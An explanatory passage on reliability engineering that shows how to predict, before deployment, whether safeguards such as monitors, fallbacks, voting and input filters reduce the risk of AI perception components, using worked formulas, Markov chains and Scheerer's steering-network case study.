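# Predicting the effect of AI safety mechanisms at design time: simulation, sensitivity analysis and the test of field data

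## What does it mean to predict a safeguard's benefit before deployment?

A safeguard, or safety mechanism, is a part of a system that engineers add to prevent, catch or limit failures in another part. In an AI system, it might be a filter that blocks unsuitable inputs, a monitor that checks each output, or a simple fallback such as braking to a stop. Safeguards take effort and computing time, and they can fail too, so a development team has to decide which are worth having, usually early on. Suppose a company is building a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and the aircraft has room for only one of two monitors. Field data, meaning records of how a system behaved in real use, would help the company choose, but nobody has flown with either monitor yet.

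The team can instead predict the benefit by building an architecture model, which describes the system's components, their connections and the ways they can fail. The team uses this model to calculate the risk of the whole system. The inputs are failure parameters, which are numbers about single components, such as the probability that a monitor misses an error on one demand. A demand is one occasion when a component or safeguard has to act, such as when it must interpret a camera image. The output is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. The company may later use that number in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

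To know what a safeguard contributed, the team must compare the residual risk with a baseline, the risk without the safeguard. Simulation makes the baseline easy to obtain, and the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) did this in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian and a monitor that stops the car when the images look faulty. They ran 53 simulations with images disturbed by effects such as smoke, sun flare and noise. Without the monitor, 15% of the scenarios ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but it also cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. It looked considerably better when judged only on detecting wrong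 outputs, because it caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors.

Any such prediction involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the difference with a coin. Knowing more about a fair coin doesn't help us predict the next toss, but we can find out whether the coin is fair by tossing it enough times. Whether an AI component makes an error on the next image is like the outcome of a toss, and its error probability is like the coin's bias, so collecting data reduces only our uncertainty about the error probability.

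### Why testing the finished system is not enough

Instead of using a model, one can build the system, run it many times and count the failures. This works well for a component that fails often, but tests of one that rarely fails usually produce a long run of successes, which only puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below roughly 3/n. A thousand such trials can therefore only support a bound of about 0.003. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that people who monitor drug safety use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered.

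Even that bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists the requirements for valid statistical testing. The tester has to draw the tests at random from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. The method of telling success from failure has to be correct, and the future has to be like the past.

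Much more testing is needed when failures must be very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of self-driving cars' safety in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of human drivers in the United States. The rule of three gives the same figure.

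Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, had made the general case for software long before, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered a faster method, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the extrapolation implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

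*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that the reasoning in *Driving to Safety* ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The post argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence beforehand, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby roughly estimate how much prior confidence helps. With no other information, n hours without failure give about a 50% chance of another n hours without failure. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, the same n hours make another 10n likely. The objection seems right, but the prior confidence needs a basis, which is mostly knowledge of the design.

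An architecture model turns that knowledge into numbers. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. They call it the "Approval Trap" to build a vehicle first and then try to prove it safe by field tests alone. In their simplified counterexample, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them see a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. From these counts they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. By multiplying these in pairs and adding the products, they predict that the whole system fails to react about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the system as a black box would take about a hundred times as much data, or 100,000 successful stops, to reach the same estimate.

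The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Butler and Finelli had shown how much this assumption can change a prediction. In one example, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. If they fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish independence at such low failure rates. A model therefore lets engineers test components instead of the whole system, but it does not remove the shortage of data, because they must still make assumptions about how the components fit together.

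### A monitor and a fallback

A very small system can show how a prediction works and how it can go wrong. Suppose an AI component makes an error with probability p on each demand, and a monitor checks every output. The monitor's coverage, c, is the probability that it catches an error when one occurs. Its false-alarm rate, a, is the probability that it raises an alarm when the output is correct. After any alarm, the system switches to a simpler or safer fallback behaviour, which fails with probability f.

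The system can now fail in two ways. The component may err and the monitor may miss it, which happens with probability p(1 − c). Or the monitor may raise an alarm and the fallback may fail. Alarms come from real errors with probability pc and from correct outputs with probability (1 − p)a, and the fallback fails on a fraction f of both. Adding these up gives the residual risk H:

H = p(1 − c) + [pc + (1 − p)a]f

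Without the safeguard the risk would simply be p, which is the baseline. The predicted benefit B is the fraction of that original risk that the safeguard removes:

B = 1 − H/p

In this example, the monitor catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct outputs, and the fallback fails 5% of the time. The table gives the result for two values of p.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
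| Missed errors | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |
| Fallback failures after a real error | 0.00045 | 0.00005 |
| Fallback failures after a false alarm | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Residual risk H | 0.00244 | 0.00114 |
| Predicted benefit B | about 76% | about −14% |

With the weaker AI component the safeguard removes three quarters of the risk. With the better one the same safeguard makes the system more dangerous than it was. The third row explains why. False alarms fall on correct outputs, and correct outputs are about equally common in both cases, so the harm from false alarms stays near 0.001 while the risk that the safeguard was there to remove has shrunk to that size. One can see this by rearranging the formula:

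B = c(1 − f) − af(1 − p)/p

The first term, 85.5% here, is the most the safeguard could achieve. The second term grows as p gets smaller, and the two cancel when p is about 0.0012. A team that knows only that its component errs between once in a hundred and once in a thousand demands therefore can't tell whether to install the monitor. Two methods address this problem. Sensitivity analysis studies how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, and interval analysis calculates the lowest and highest output that the possible inputs allow.

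False alarms can be dangerous in practice. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, so it took the aircraft's real roll rates as a sign of a faulty data connection. The automatic reset that this triggered blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover the aircraft. Because a false alarm may do more or less damage than a missed error, Littlewood and Rushby's risk formula weights each by the harm it does, unlike the formula above, which counts every failure alike. In their analysis, a monitor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a flaw that makes it miss failures already reduces that part of the risk a great deal. For flaws that cause false alarms, they suggest a chance of around one in a million, unless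 the consequences are mild or tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar effect with a monitor that checks emergency landing zones for a drone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how well it spotted unsafe zones, but about a third when judged by the safety of the zone the drone finally chose, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse ones. In some cases the monitor increased the hazard.

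Measured values of c and a can also be much worse than those in the table. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a runway detector with 2,212 synthetic images. By a strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. Together, the monitors reduced undetected errors to 10.5% of all images, but they also rejected correct detections on 31.1% of all images. In the notation above, c is about 0.48 and a about 0.39. These figures assume a perfect fallback, so every rejected image counts as safe. With a fallback that fails 5% of the time, the benefit falls from 48% to 38%. If the detector then improved until it erred on only 1% of images, and the monitors and fallback stayed the same, the system with monitors would be about two and a half times as risky as the detector alone.

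It is also doubtful that the monitors' coverage would stay the same. Dario and colleagues' monitor for unusual images caught about 20% of the errors on the ordinary test set and nearly all of them under heavy artificial noise. Coverage depends on the operational profile as well as the monitor, so a value measured on one mix of inputs may not hold for another.

### Sign, ranking and absolute risk

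A prediction can serve to answer three questions, and they do not require the same knowledge.

The benefit is positive if the safeguard reduces risk and negative if it increases it. In the example, the benefit is positive whenever p is above about 0.0012, so good evidence that p exceeds 0.005 is enough to establish the sign. The sign is harder to establish when components are reliable, and a cautious estimate of p can then be misleading. Suppose the AI component passes 1,000 tests without an error. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 for p, and an analyst who cautiously puts that value into the formula gets a benefit of 52%. But if p is really 0.0005, which the tests do not rule out, the safeguard more than doubles the risk. Overestimating p makes the safeguard look better than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn more generally in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator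 Problems* that upper bounds chosen for the sake of caution may backfire in later predictions and decisions.

Ranking means deciding which design is better, and this is sometimes possible even when much is unknown. A fallback that fails 2% of the time beats one that fails 5% of the time at every value of p, if all else is equal. Other rankings depend on p. For example, a monitor that catches only 70% of errors but raises false alarms on just 0.5% of correct outputs is worse than the monitor in the table at p = 0.01, with a benefit of 64% against 76%, but better at p = 0.001, with 42% against −14%. The order changes at a p of about 0.004. Analysts can also make a ranking unreliable by using pessimistic bounds for one design and best estimates for another. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three bounds makes them even more pessimistic, and that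 comparisons between interventions may then be incoherent.

Absolute risk is H itself, which a regulator with a fixed limit would want to know. In the example, it is less sensitive to p than the benefit is. With the other figures fixed, H = 0.001 + 0.144p, so it stays between 0.001 and 0.0025 for any p up to 0.01, while the benefit falls from 76% at p = 0.01 to far below zero as p approaches zero. The 0.001 is the false-alarm rate times the fallback's failure probability, so it remains even if the AI component never errs. To claim a residual risk below one in a million with the 5% fallback, a team would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 50,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 150,000 correct outputs in a row without a false alarm, and the team would still have to account for missed errors.

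## How is a system with safeguards turned into a model that can be calculated?

The formula for a monitor and a fallback was short because the system had only three parts, and each acted at most once per demand. Larger systems branch, repeat steps and share parts. Engineers therefore describe the structure first and then use a standard method to calculate the result. The main methods are trees, Markov chains, Bayesian networks and simulation.

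### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with an event, here a demand on the AI component, and branches at each later event that affects the outcome. Here it branches on whether the output is correct, whether the monitor raises an alarm and, if it does, whether the fallback works, which gives six paths. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in failure. In the earlier example, these are the first three rows of the table, and their probabilities add up to the residual risk H.

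To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the system failure at the top and works backwards through its direct causes until every branch ends in an event whose probability someone can estimate. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probabilities roughly add if they are small. In the example, the system fails if the component makes an error and the monitor misses it, or if the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback fails. The tree represents each of these combinations with an AND gate and joins them with an OR gate at the top.

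Both trees need a probability for every branch or basic event, and they suit systems in which each part acts a fixed number of times. In *Integrated Software Architecture-Based Reliability Prediction for IT Systems*, Brosch (2012) considers AND and OR relations too simple to describe how software components use one another. A language-model agent, for example, may search and read the results any number of times, and a tree would need new branches for each repetition.

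### Markov chains over components

A Markov chain can represent such loops. It describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Roger Cheung applied Markov chains to software in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980), and according to Brosch, many later methods follow that model.

Each component is a state. Component i works correctly with probability R_i each time it runs, and then passes control to component j with probability P_ij. The probability that it works and hands over to j is

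Q_ij = R_i · P_ij

With the remaining probability, 1 − R_i, the run ends in failure. The last component, n, completes the run successfully with probability R_n. The matrix Q gives the probabilities of getting from one component to another in one step, Q² in two steps, and so on. Adding up all the powers covers runs of any length, and the sum I + Q + Q² + … equals (I − Q)^−1, where I is the identity matrix. The reliability of the whole system is therefore

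R = [(I − Q)^−1]_1n · R_n

Take an assistant with three components: a planner, a database lookup and a writer that produces the answer. Their reliabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98. The planner requests a lookup half the time and otherwise hands over to the writer. A lookup always returns to the planner, so there is one lookup per request on average. The matrix Q is then:

| From | To planner | To lookup | To writer |
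|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Lookup | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row of (I − Q)^−1 is 1.888, 0.934 and 0.934. These are the average numbers of times the planner, the lookup and the writer run per request. The last number is also the probability of reaching the writer. Multiplying it by 0.98 gives a reliability of 0.916, so about 8.4% of requests fail. Multiplying each component's average number of runs by its failure probability shows that the planner contributes 1.89 percentage points of the failures, the lookup 4.67 and the writer 1.87. A safeguard for the lookup could therefore prevent the most failures.

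The result depends on the users as well as the components, which explains the title of Cheung's paper. If users start asking harder questions and the planner calls for a lookup 80% of the time, or an average of four lookups per request, the failure rate rises to 21.6%, even though every component is as reliable as before.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the chain has no memory. A planner that has already made five lookups is probably closer to finishing than one that has made none, but the model gives both the same probability of finishing next. Brosch notes that a chain may therefore allow more repetitions than the real system does, and that analysts usually choose the transition probabilities so that at least the average number is right. This works well in the example, where 8.4% of requests fail, compared with 8.8% if every request took exactly one lookup.

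Engineers can use records of real runs to test the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that groups the steps of language-model agents into states, fits a Cheung-style chain and rejects it if it fits badly. One test compares the predicted and observed number of steps to success. Another checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the fit. On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous state did matter, only the second test detected the problem, and it did so every time. The fitted chains also predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage points on new runs from seven other artificial systems. Those systems were Markov chains, however, so the result is little evidence that the method would be as accurate for real agents.

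Cheung's model also treats every component failure as a system failure. Banerjee and Sarkar (2007), in *Reliability of Module Based Software System*, relax this assumption for control software that runs in a loop. They count undetected failures as catastrophic. Detected failures count as benign, because the program can issue a safe output and recover, and become catastrophic only if they last longer than a set number of cycles. This suits a vehicle, which can usually keep driving safely after discarding one camera image but not after discarding a long series of them.

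### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain fact as a variable and draws arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Werling and colleagues use such a network for their three voting sensors. They don't know the sensors' exact failure probabilities, so they include these as variables too, and the result also reflects the uncertainty about them.

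Networks are most useful when one condition affects several components. Suppose 10% of images show fog. A detector errs on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors on clear images but only 50% on foggy ones. The probability of a missed error is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.0105. Multiplying the detector's overall error rate (2.9%) by the monitor's average miss rate (9.5%) would instead give about 0.0028, just over a quarter of the correct value. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If an error was missed, the probability that the image was foggy is about 96%.

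The tables grow quickly, however. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and few teams have the data to fill them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a repeating process needs a copy of the network for each time step.

### How four safeguards enter a model

Each kind of safeguard changes the structure of the model in its own way and brings new failure parameters with it.

| Safeguard | Change to the model | New failure parameters |
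|---|---|---|
| Monitor with fallback | A fallback state that the system enters after an alarm | Coverage, false-alarm rate, failure probability of the fallback |
| Voting among versions | One state for the whole group, which fails if most versions are wrong | Failure probability of each version and of the voter, probability that versions fail together |
| Input filter | A branch before the component | Share of unsuitable inputs, error probability on each kind of input, rates of correct and false rejection, failure probability of the fallback |
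| Adaptation at run time | One chain for each configuration, with switches between them | Reliability in each configuration, probabilities of a missed, late, needless or failed switch |

In Cheung's chain, a component with a monitor has three possible outcomes. Let R be the probability that the component's output is correct, a the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on a correct output, and c the probability that it detects an error. The run continues with a correct output with probability R(1 − a), switches to the fallback after an alarm with probability Ra + (1 − R)c, and fails because of an undetected error with probability (1 − R)(1 − c).

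Suppose a voter takes the majority output of three versions of a component, each of which errs with probability 0.01. If the versions err independently and the voter never fails, at least two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, identify dependence between component failures as a particular difficulty for such predictions.

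Instead of voting, the system could run one version and keep the other two as backups. Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, combine a component and its backups into one state that fails only if all of them fail. Their formula assumes that the system always notices when a version has failed. For the same three versions, it gives a failure probability of one in a million, about 300 times lower than with voting. If a test catches only 90% of errors, the first version alone lets through 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, more than three times the risk with voting. The number of backups then hardly matters, because most of the remaining risk comes from errors the test misses.

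An input filter can only prevent errors that come from recognisably unsuitable inputs. Suppose 5% of inputs are unsuitable, and the component errs on 20% of these and on 0.5% of the rest. The filter rejects 80% of the unsuitable inputs and 2% of the others, and a fallback that fails 5% of the time handles the rejected ones. The risk falls from 1.48% to 0.96%, a relative reduction of 35%. If only 1% of inputs are unsuitable in real use, the same filter reduces the risk by only about 4%. A team therefore has to know the operational profile, in this case the share of unsuitable inputs in real use, to predict a filter's benefit.

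An adaptive system changes its own configuration when conditions change. In *Runtime Software Architecture-Based Reliability Prediction for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) modelled a news website that reacts when its processor load reaches 80%. It could add a server and use all three at the same time, keep two servers and send only text, or add a server and let the three take turns. The model's transition probabilities imply failure rates of about 1.14%, 0.76% and 0.83%, respectively. The first option does worst because the model requires all three servers to work. The model describes the site after each change but has no state for the change itself, so the results don't account for a switch that fails or comes too late. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did no sensitivity analysis, which makes the small difference between the second and third options hard to trust.

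### Palladio: from a design drawing to a Markov chain

The Palladio Component Model lets software architects describe a design by its components, how they connect, which computers they run on and how people use the system, instead of writing out a transition matrix by hand. Brosch extended it to predict reliability. Designers add a failure probability to each processing step and network connection, and an average time to failure and time to repair to each piece of hardware. The tool converts the description into a Markov chain and solves it. In its standard mode, it does a separate calculation for every combination of working and broken hardware, so each additional piece of hardware doubles the number of calculations.

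Palladio models a safeguard as a "recovery action", for which the designer specifies a first behaviour, an alternative, and the types of failure that trigger the alternative. *Reliability Prediction for Component-based Software Architectures*, the tool's page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also classes the natural limits of methods such as image recognition as software failures. An AI component can therefore be modelled as a step with a fixed failure probability. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) extended Palladio to cases where that probability depends on the conditions.

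Brosch compared six designs for a service that stores and processes audio files. When users downloaded single files, the original design had a predicted failure probability of about 1.5 in 10,000. The best design, which combined a server with spare hardware and better processing software, had a predicted probability of about 7 in a million, a 22-fold improvement. When users downloaded an average of 30 files at a time, the best design was only about five times better than the original. The spare hardware mainly prevents hardware failures, but downloading more files adds chances for software and network failures while the contribution of hardware failures stays the same. When Brosch changed groups of inputs by a factor of ten, the ranking of the designs held for single downloads but not for bulk downloads.

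### Simulation and the cost of rare events

Some systems are too complicated to solve exactly but can be simulated. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer runs the model many times, decides each uncertain event by a random draw and counts the failures. A discrete-event simulation also keeps a clock that jumps from one event to the next, so it can represent queues, repair times and hardware that breaks while another part is waiting for it. It needs the same probabilities as the other models, plus the timing of events.

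The result contains sampling error. If the failure probability is q and the simulation runs N times, the relative standard error is

√((1 − q)/(qN))

For q = 10⁻⁵ and a relative standard error of 10%, N has to be about 10⁷, because ten million runs produce about 100 failures and that count typically varies by about 10. Being within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

Brosch had this problem when checking the Markov calculation against a simulation. To see enough failures in 10,000 runs, Brosch made them 1,000 times more likely, and the two methods then agreed closely. This is good evidence that the tool solves its models correctly, but it doesn't test the architecture or the assumed failure probabilities, because both methods used the same ones. Another simulation used the original values and covered 50 years of operation. No request failed because of hardware in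 the first three years, so early field data can look much better than a prediction that is correct in the long run.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs without changing the quantity that the simulation estimates. Suppose a system fails only if two independent components fail together, each with probability 0.00316, which makes q about 10⁻⁵. The simulation can let each component fail half the time, so that both fail in a quarter of the runs. Each of these runs is then weighted by the true probability of the outcome divided by its probability in the simulation, so it counts as (0.00316/0.5)², or about 0.00004, instead of 1. A quarter of 0.00004 is 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is still correct on average. About 300 runs give the precision that previously took ten million.

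To make rare failures more frequent in a simulation, the analyst has to know where failures come from. If the system had a second, equally likely way to fail and the simulation kept it at its natural probability of 10⁻⁵, 300 runs would almost certainly miss it. The estimate would then be half the true risk, even though it would look precise.

Fault injection applies a similar idea to real components. Engineers cause errors on purpose and count how many the safeguard handles. If a component errs once in 1,000 demands, collecting 100 natural errors takes about 100,000 demands, but engineers can inject 100 in an afternoon. If the safeguard handles 90 of them, its coverage on such errors is about 90%, give or take six percentage points.

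However, injected errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Dario and colleagues' monitor for unusual images, for example, did far better under artificial noise than on ordinary images. Fault injection also can't show how often errors occur, because the engineers set that rate. Brosch injected faults into a working prototype of the audio service and ran it 4,000 times. The share of requests that the system answered from its temporary store ranged from 8% to 84% between test runs. Once the model included the observed share, its predictions matched the measured failure rates. The structure of the model was evidently right, but the experiment could not test the failure probabilities.

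### What the model leaves out

All these methods account only for what someone has put into the model. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for dangerous malfunctions, starts from a description of what the vehicle should do. If that description doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to bad roads, driving fast into a pothole is not a malfunction, so nobody derives a safety requirement or adds a safeguard, and the calculated risk from potholes is zero.

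A wrong connection in the model can distort the result as much as a missing failure mode. Suppose that, in the monitor example with p = 0.01, all the component's errors come from a faulty speed sensor, and that the fallback uses the same sensor. The fallback then fails after every real error instead of after 5% of them. The residual risk rises from 0.0024 to 0.011, which is slightly higher than without any safeguard. The model would miss this even though all its numbers for the component and the monitor were correct.

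People may also change how they use a system once it has a safeguard. Suppose the assistant from the Markov example gets a second database that takes over whenever a lookup fails, and that itself fails 10% of the time. If the system notices every failed lookup, the share of failed requests falls from 8.4% to 4.4%. If users then learn that the assistant is more dependable and bring it harder questions, which take four lookups on average instead of one, the failure rate goes back up to 8.5%. Without the second database, 21.6% of these harder requests would fail, so the safeguard still prevents about 60% of failures, but a comparison of records from before and after its introduction will show no improvement.

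## How can an AI component be modelled when its failure probability is unknown?

The calculations so far took the reliability of each component as given. For an AI component, this number is hard to obtain, partly because it varies with the input. A camera network that works well at noon may do badly at dusk. In addition, no part of the system can determine for certain during use whether an output is right. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle. Human labels can serve as the oracle in a test, but a car has no oracle on the road, and if it had one, it could use that instead of the network.

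Scheerer's extension of Palladio uses a table of probabilities in place of the missing oracle. Scheerer and Reussner presented an early version in a 2021 conference paper, *Reliability Prediction of Self-Adaptive Systems Managing Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, and Scheerer's 2023 dissertation gives the full method.

### The sensitivity model

Scheerer calls the table a sensitivity model. For each combination of observable conditions, it gives the probability that the component's output is right:

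P(success | φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_N)

Each φ is something that engineers or the system can observe, such as the brightness of an image. Despite the similar name, this is not a sensitivity analysis of the whole risk model. One of Scheerer's examples is a robot arm that works beside people and relies on a camera network to detect parts of their bodies. The arm stays in one place, so its surroundings change little and the table needs only two conditions, brightness and sensor noise. An expert who knows the setting well can fill in such a table by hand. Otherwise, engineers vary the conditions in test images with known answers and record how the component performs.

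The tool then takes the conditions one at a time. For each combination φ, it enters the component's failure probability into the architecture model and calculates the reliability of the whole system, R(φ), with Brosch's method. The overall reliability is the average of these results, weighted by how often each combination occurs:

R = Σ P(φ) · R(φ)

An input filter turns some noisy images into clean ones, so it changes how often the component meets each condition but leaves the table unchanged. A group of redundant networks has its own table because their combined output has a different chance of being right.

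The method works only if the listed conditions account for most of the variation in reliability. Suppose a steering network fails on 3% of images of straight roads and 15% of images of bends, and bends make up 21% of the test images. A table that lists only brightness and blur would give a failure probability of about 5.5%. On a mountain road where 60% of the images show bends, the true figure would be 10.2%, but the table would still give 5.5% if brightness and blur were unchanged.

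### Two steering networks

Scheerer tried the method on two networks from a contest held by the online school Udacity, in which teams trained networks to steer a car from camera images. Chauffeur, which came third, extracts 100 features from each image and predicts the steering angle from the features of 100 images. Rambo, which came second, merges the results of three smaller networks that process three consecutive images. As a safeguard, Scheerer also averaged the angles from both networks.

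The contest's final test set has 5,614 images with the correct angle for each. Scheerer made one altered copy of every image, choosing at random whether to blur it, change its brightness, or do both. The program changed brightness by adding a constant between 10 and 100 to every pixel or subtracting it. This produced roughly 1,900 images with blur alone and about 900 in each of the other four conditions (brighter, darker, blurred and brighter, blurred and darker).

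A predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right, so the method needs a rule that turns the size of the errors into a probability of success. Scheerer used the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and the correct angle:

success = 1 − RMSE_local / (λ · RMSE_avg)

RMSE_local is the error in one condition. RMSE_avg is the error on the original images, averaged over the two networks and their combination. Scheerer set the constant λ to 20, so a component whose error equals RMSE_avg fails with a probability of 1/20. The success probability is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number, and to 0.5 if the test set has no images for a condition.

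The table shows the results. The shares in the second column are assumptions because the contest provided no data on how often a car meets each condition.

| Images | Assumed share | Chauffeur | Rambo | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, normal light | 28% | 0.9448 | 0.9456 | 0.9596 |
| Sharp, dark | 21% | 0.9330 | 0.9411 | 0.9562 |
| Sharp, bright | 21% | 0.9305 | 0.9434 | 0.9543 |
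| Blurred, normal light | 12% | 0.9347 | 0.9365 | 0.9542 |
| Blurred, dark | 9% | 0.9374 | 0.9462 | 0.9561 |
| Blurred, bright | 9% | 0.9248 | 0.9435 | 0.9523 |
| Component, all images | 100% | 0.9356 | 0.9429 | 0.9561 |
| Whole system | | 0.9170 | 0.9242 | 0.9372 |

For the last row, Scheerer needed a model of the rest of the car's software. The contest didn't specify one, so Scheerer assembled a generic design from the literature, with components for localisation, distance measurement, planning and control. With a perfect steering component, this system would have a reliability of 0.9798.

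### What the steering results depend on

In every column, the system figure is about 0.98 times the component figure. The modelled car works only if both the steering component and everything else work, and the designs differ only in the steering component. The systems therefore had to rank in the same order as the components.

This matters because the ranking was Scheerer's main test of the method. The predictions satisfied all of the dissertation's "plausibility assertions", such as that a more accurate component must lead to a more reliable system, both overall and in each condition. The test was of some use because a violation would have exposed a mistake in the tool, but it could hardly show whether 0.9170 was close to the true value.

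Scheerer's stated reasons for this choice are that there was no ground truth and no comparable method to serve as a baseline, that building a real system to measure would have taken a lot of work, and that its failures would have been too rare to measure accurately. Scheerer also argues that accuracy needed no new test because Brosch had already validated the underlying calculation. That is fair for the arithmetic, but the probabilities in the sensitivity model are new, and Brosch's work provides no evidence for them.

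The absolute values depend heavily on λ. Halving λ to 10 doubles every failure probability of the steering component and lowers the predicted reliability of the car with Chauffeur from 0.917 to about 0.854. Neither value is plausible as the probability of processing one image without failure, because at ten images a second, a reliability of 0.917 would mean a failure nearly every second.

The rule also treats the size of errors as if it were their frequency. Chauffeur's RMSE on the original images is 0.0577, on a scale where 1 is the largest steering angle. A network would have this RMSE if it were off by 5.8% of the largest angle on every image, or if it were exactly right on 299 images out of 300 and off by the largest angle on the other one. The rule gives both networks a failure probability of 5.5%, although the first might stay in its lane all day and the second would occasionally swerve.

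A more meaningful method would be to decide how large an error the car can tolerate and count the images on which the network exceeds it. But 900 images per condition are too few to establish a very low failure probability. Even if the network failed on none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.3%.

Comparisons between components depend less on λ. Averaging the two networks gives a failure probability 23% lower than Rambo's alone, and this percentage is the same for any λ that keeps the probabilities between zero and one. The benefit for the whole car changes with λ, because the other components' failures don't depend on it. The predicted reduction in system failures is 17% when λ is 20 and 8% when λ is 100.

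Even the 23% is a measurement rather than a prediction. Scheerer ran both networks on the test images, found that averaging reduced the RMSE from about 0.057 to 0.042, and entered the resulting probabilities in the model. A team can measure this gain without an architecture model if it has both networks and a labelled test set. Until it has trained the second network, it can't fill in the table, because the gain depends on how often the two networks make the same errors.

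### A filter that removes blur

Scheerer also modelled a filter that removes blur from images before they reach the network. Here the architecture model did produce a prediction, since nobody ran a filter on real images. The model moves the share of each blurred condition to the sharp condition with the same brightness. Chauffeur's success probability rises from 0.9356 to about 0.9370, which means the filter prevents about 2% of Chauffeur's failures. The reliability of the car rises from 0.9170 to 0.9183.

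This depends on the assumption that 30% of images are blurred. If only 3% were, the filter would prevent about 0.2% of the failures. If all of them were, it would still prevent less than 7%, because blur makes little difference to the network in these tests.

Scheerer assumed that the filter removes all blur and set both the filter and the averaging step never to fail, so that only the steering component would affect the comparison. That suits a test of the tool, but a designer would need to know how reliable the safeguard is. The filter's benefit for Chauffeur would disappear if the filter failed on about 0.14% of images. The averaging step could fail more often, on 1.4% of images, before the pair became worse than Rambo alone.

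The table implies that the filter does harm for Rambo in the dark, where Rambo fails on 5.4% of blurred images and 5.9% of sharp ones. The filter's predicted benefit would be negative if more than about 64% of images were dark and the rest had normal light.

Rambo may have done better on dark, blurred images than on dark, sharp ones only because their scenes were easier. Each test image received only one alteration, so the two groups showed different scenes and the comparison cannot establish that blur helped. Applying every alteration to every image would have removed this problem with little extra effort. Scheerer did not intend the case as a study of blur and says that blur and brightness are generally poor conditions for analysing the reliability of self-driving cars.

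### Simulating safeguards that adapt

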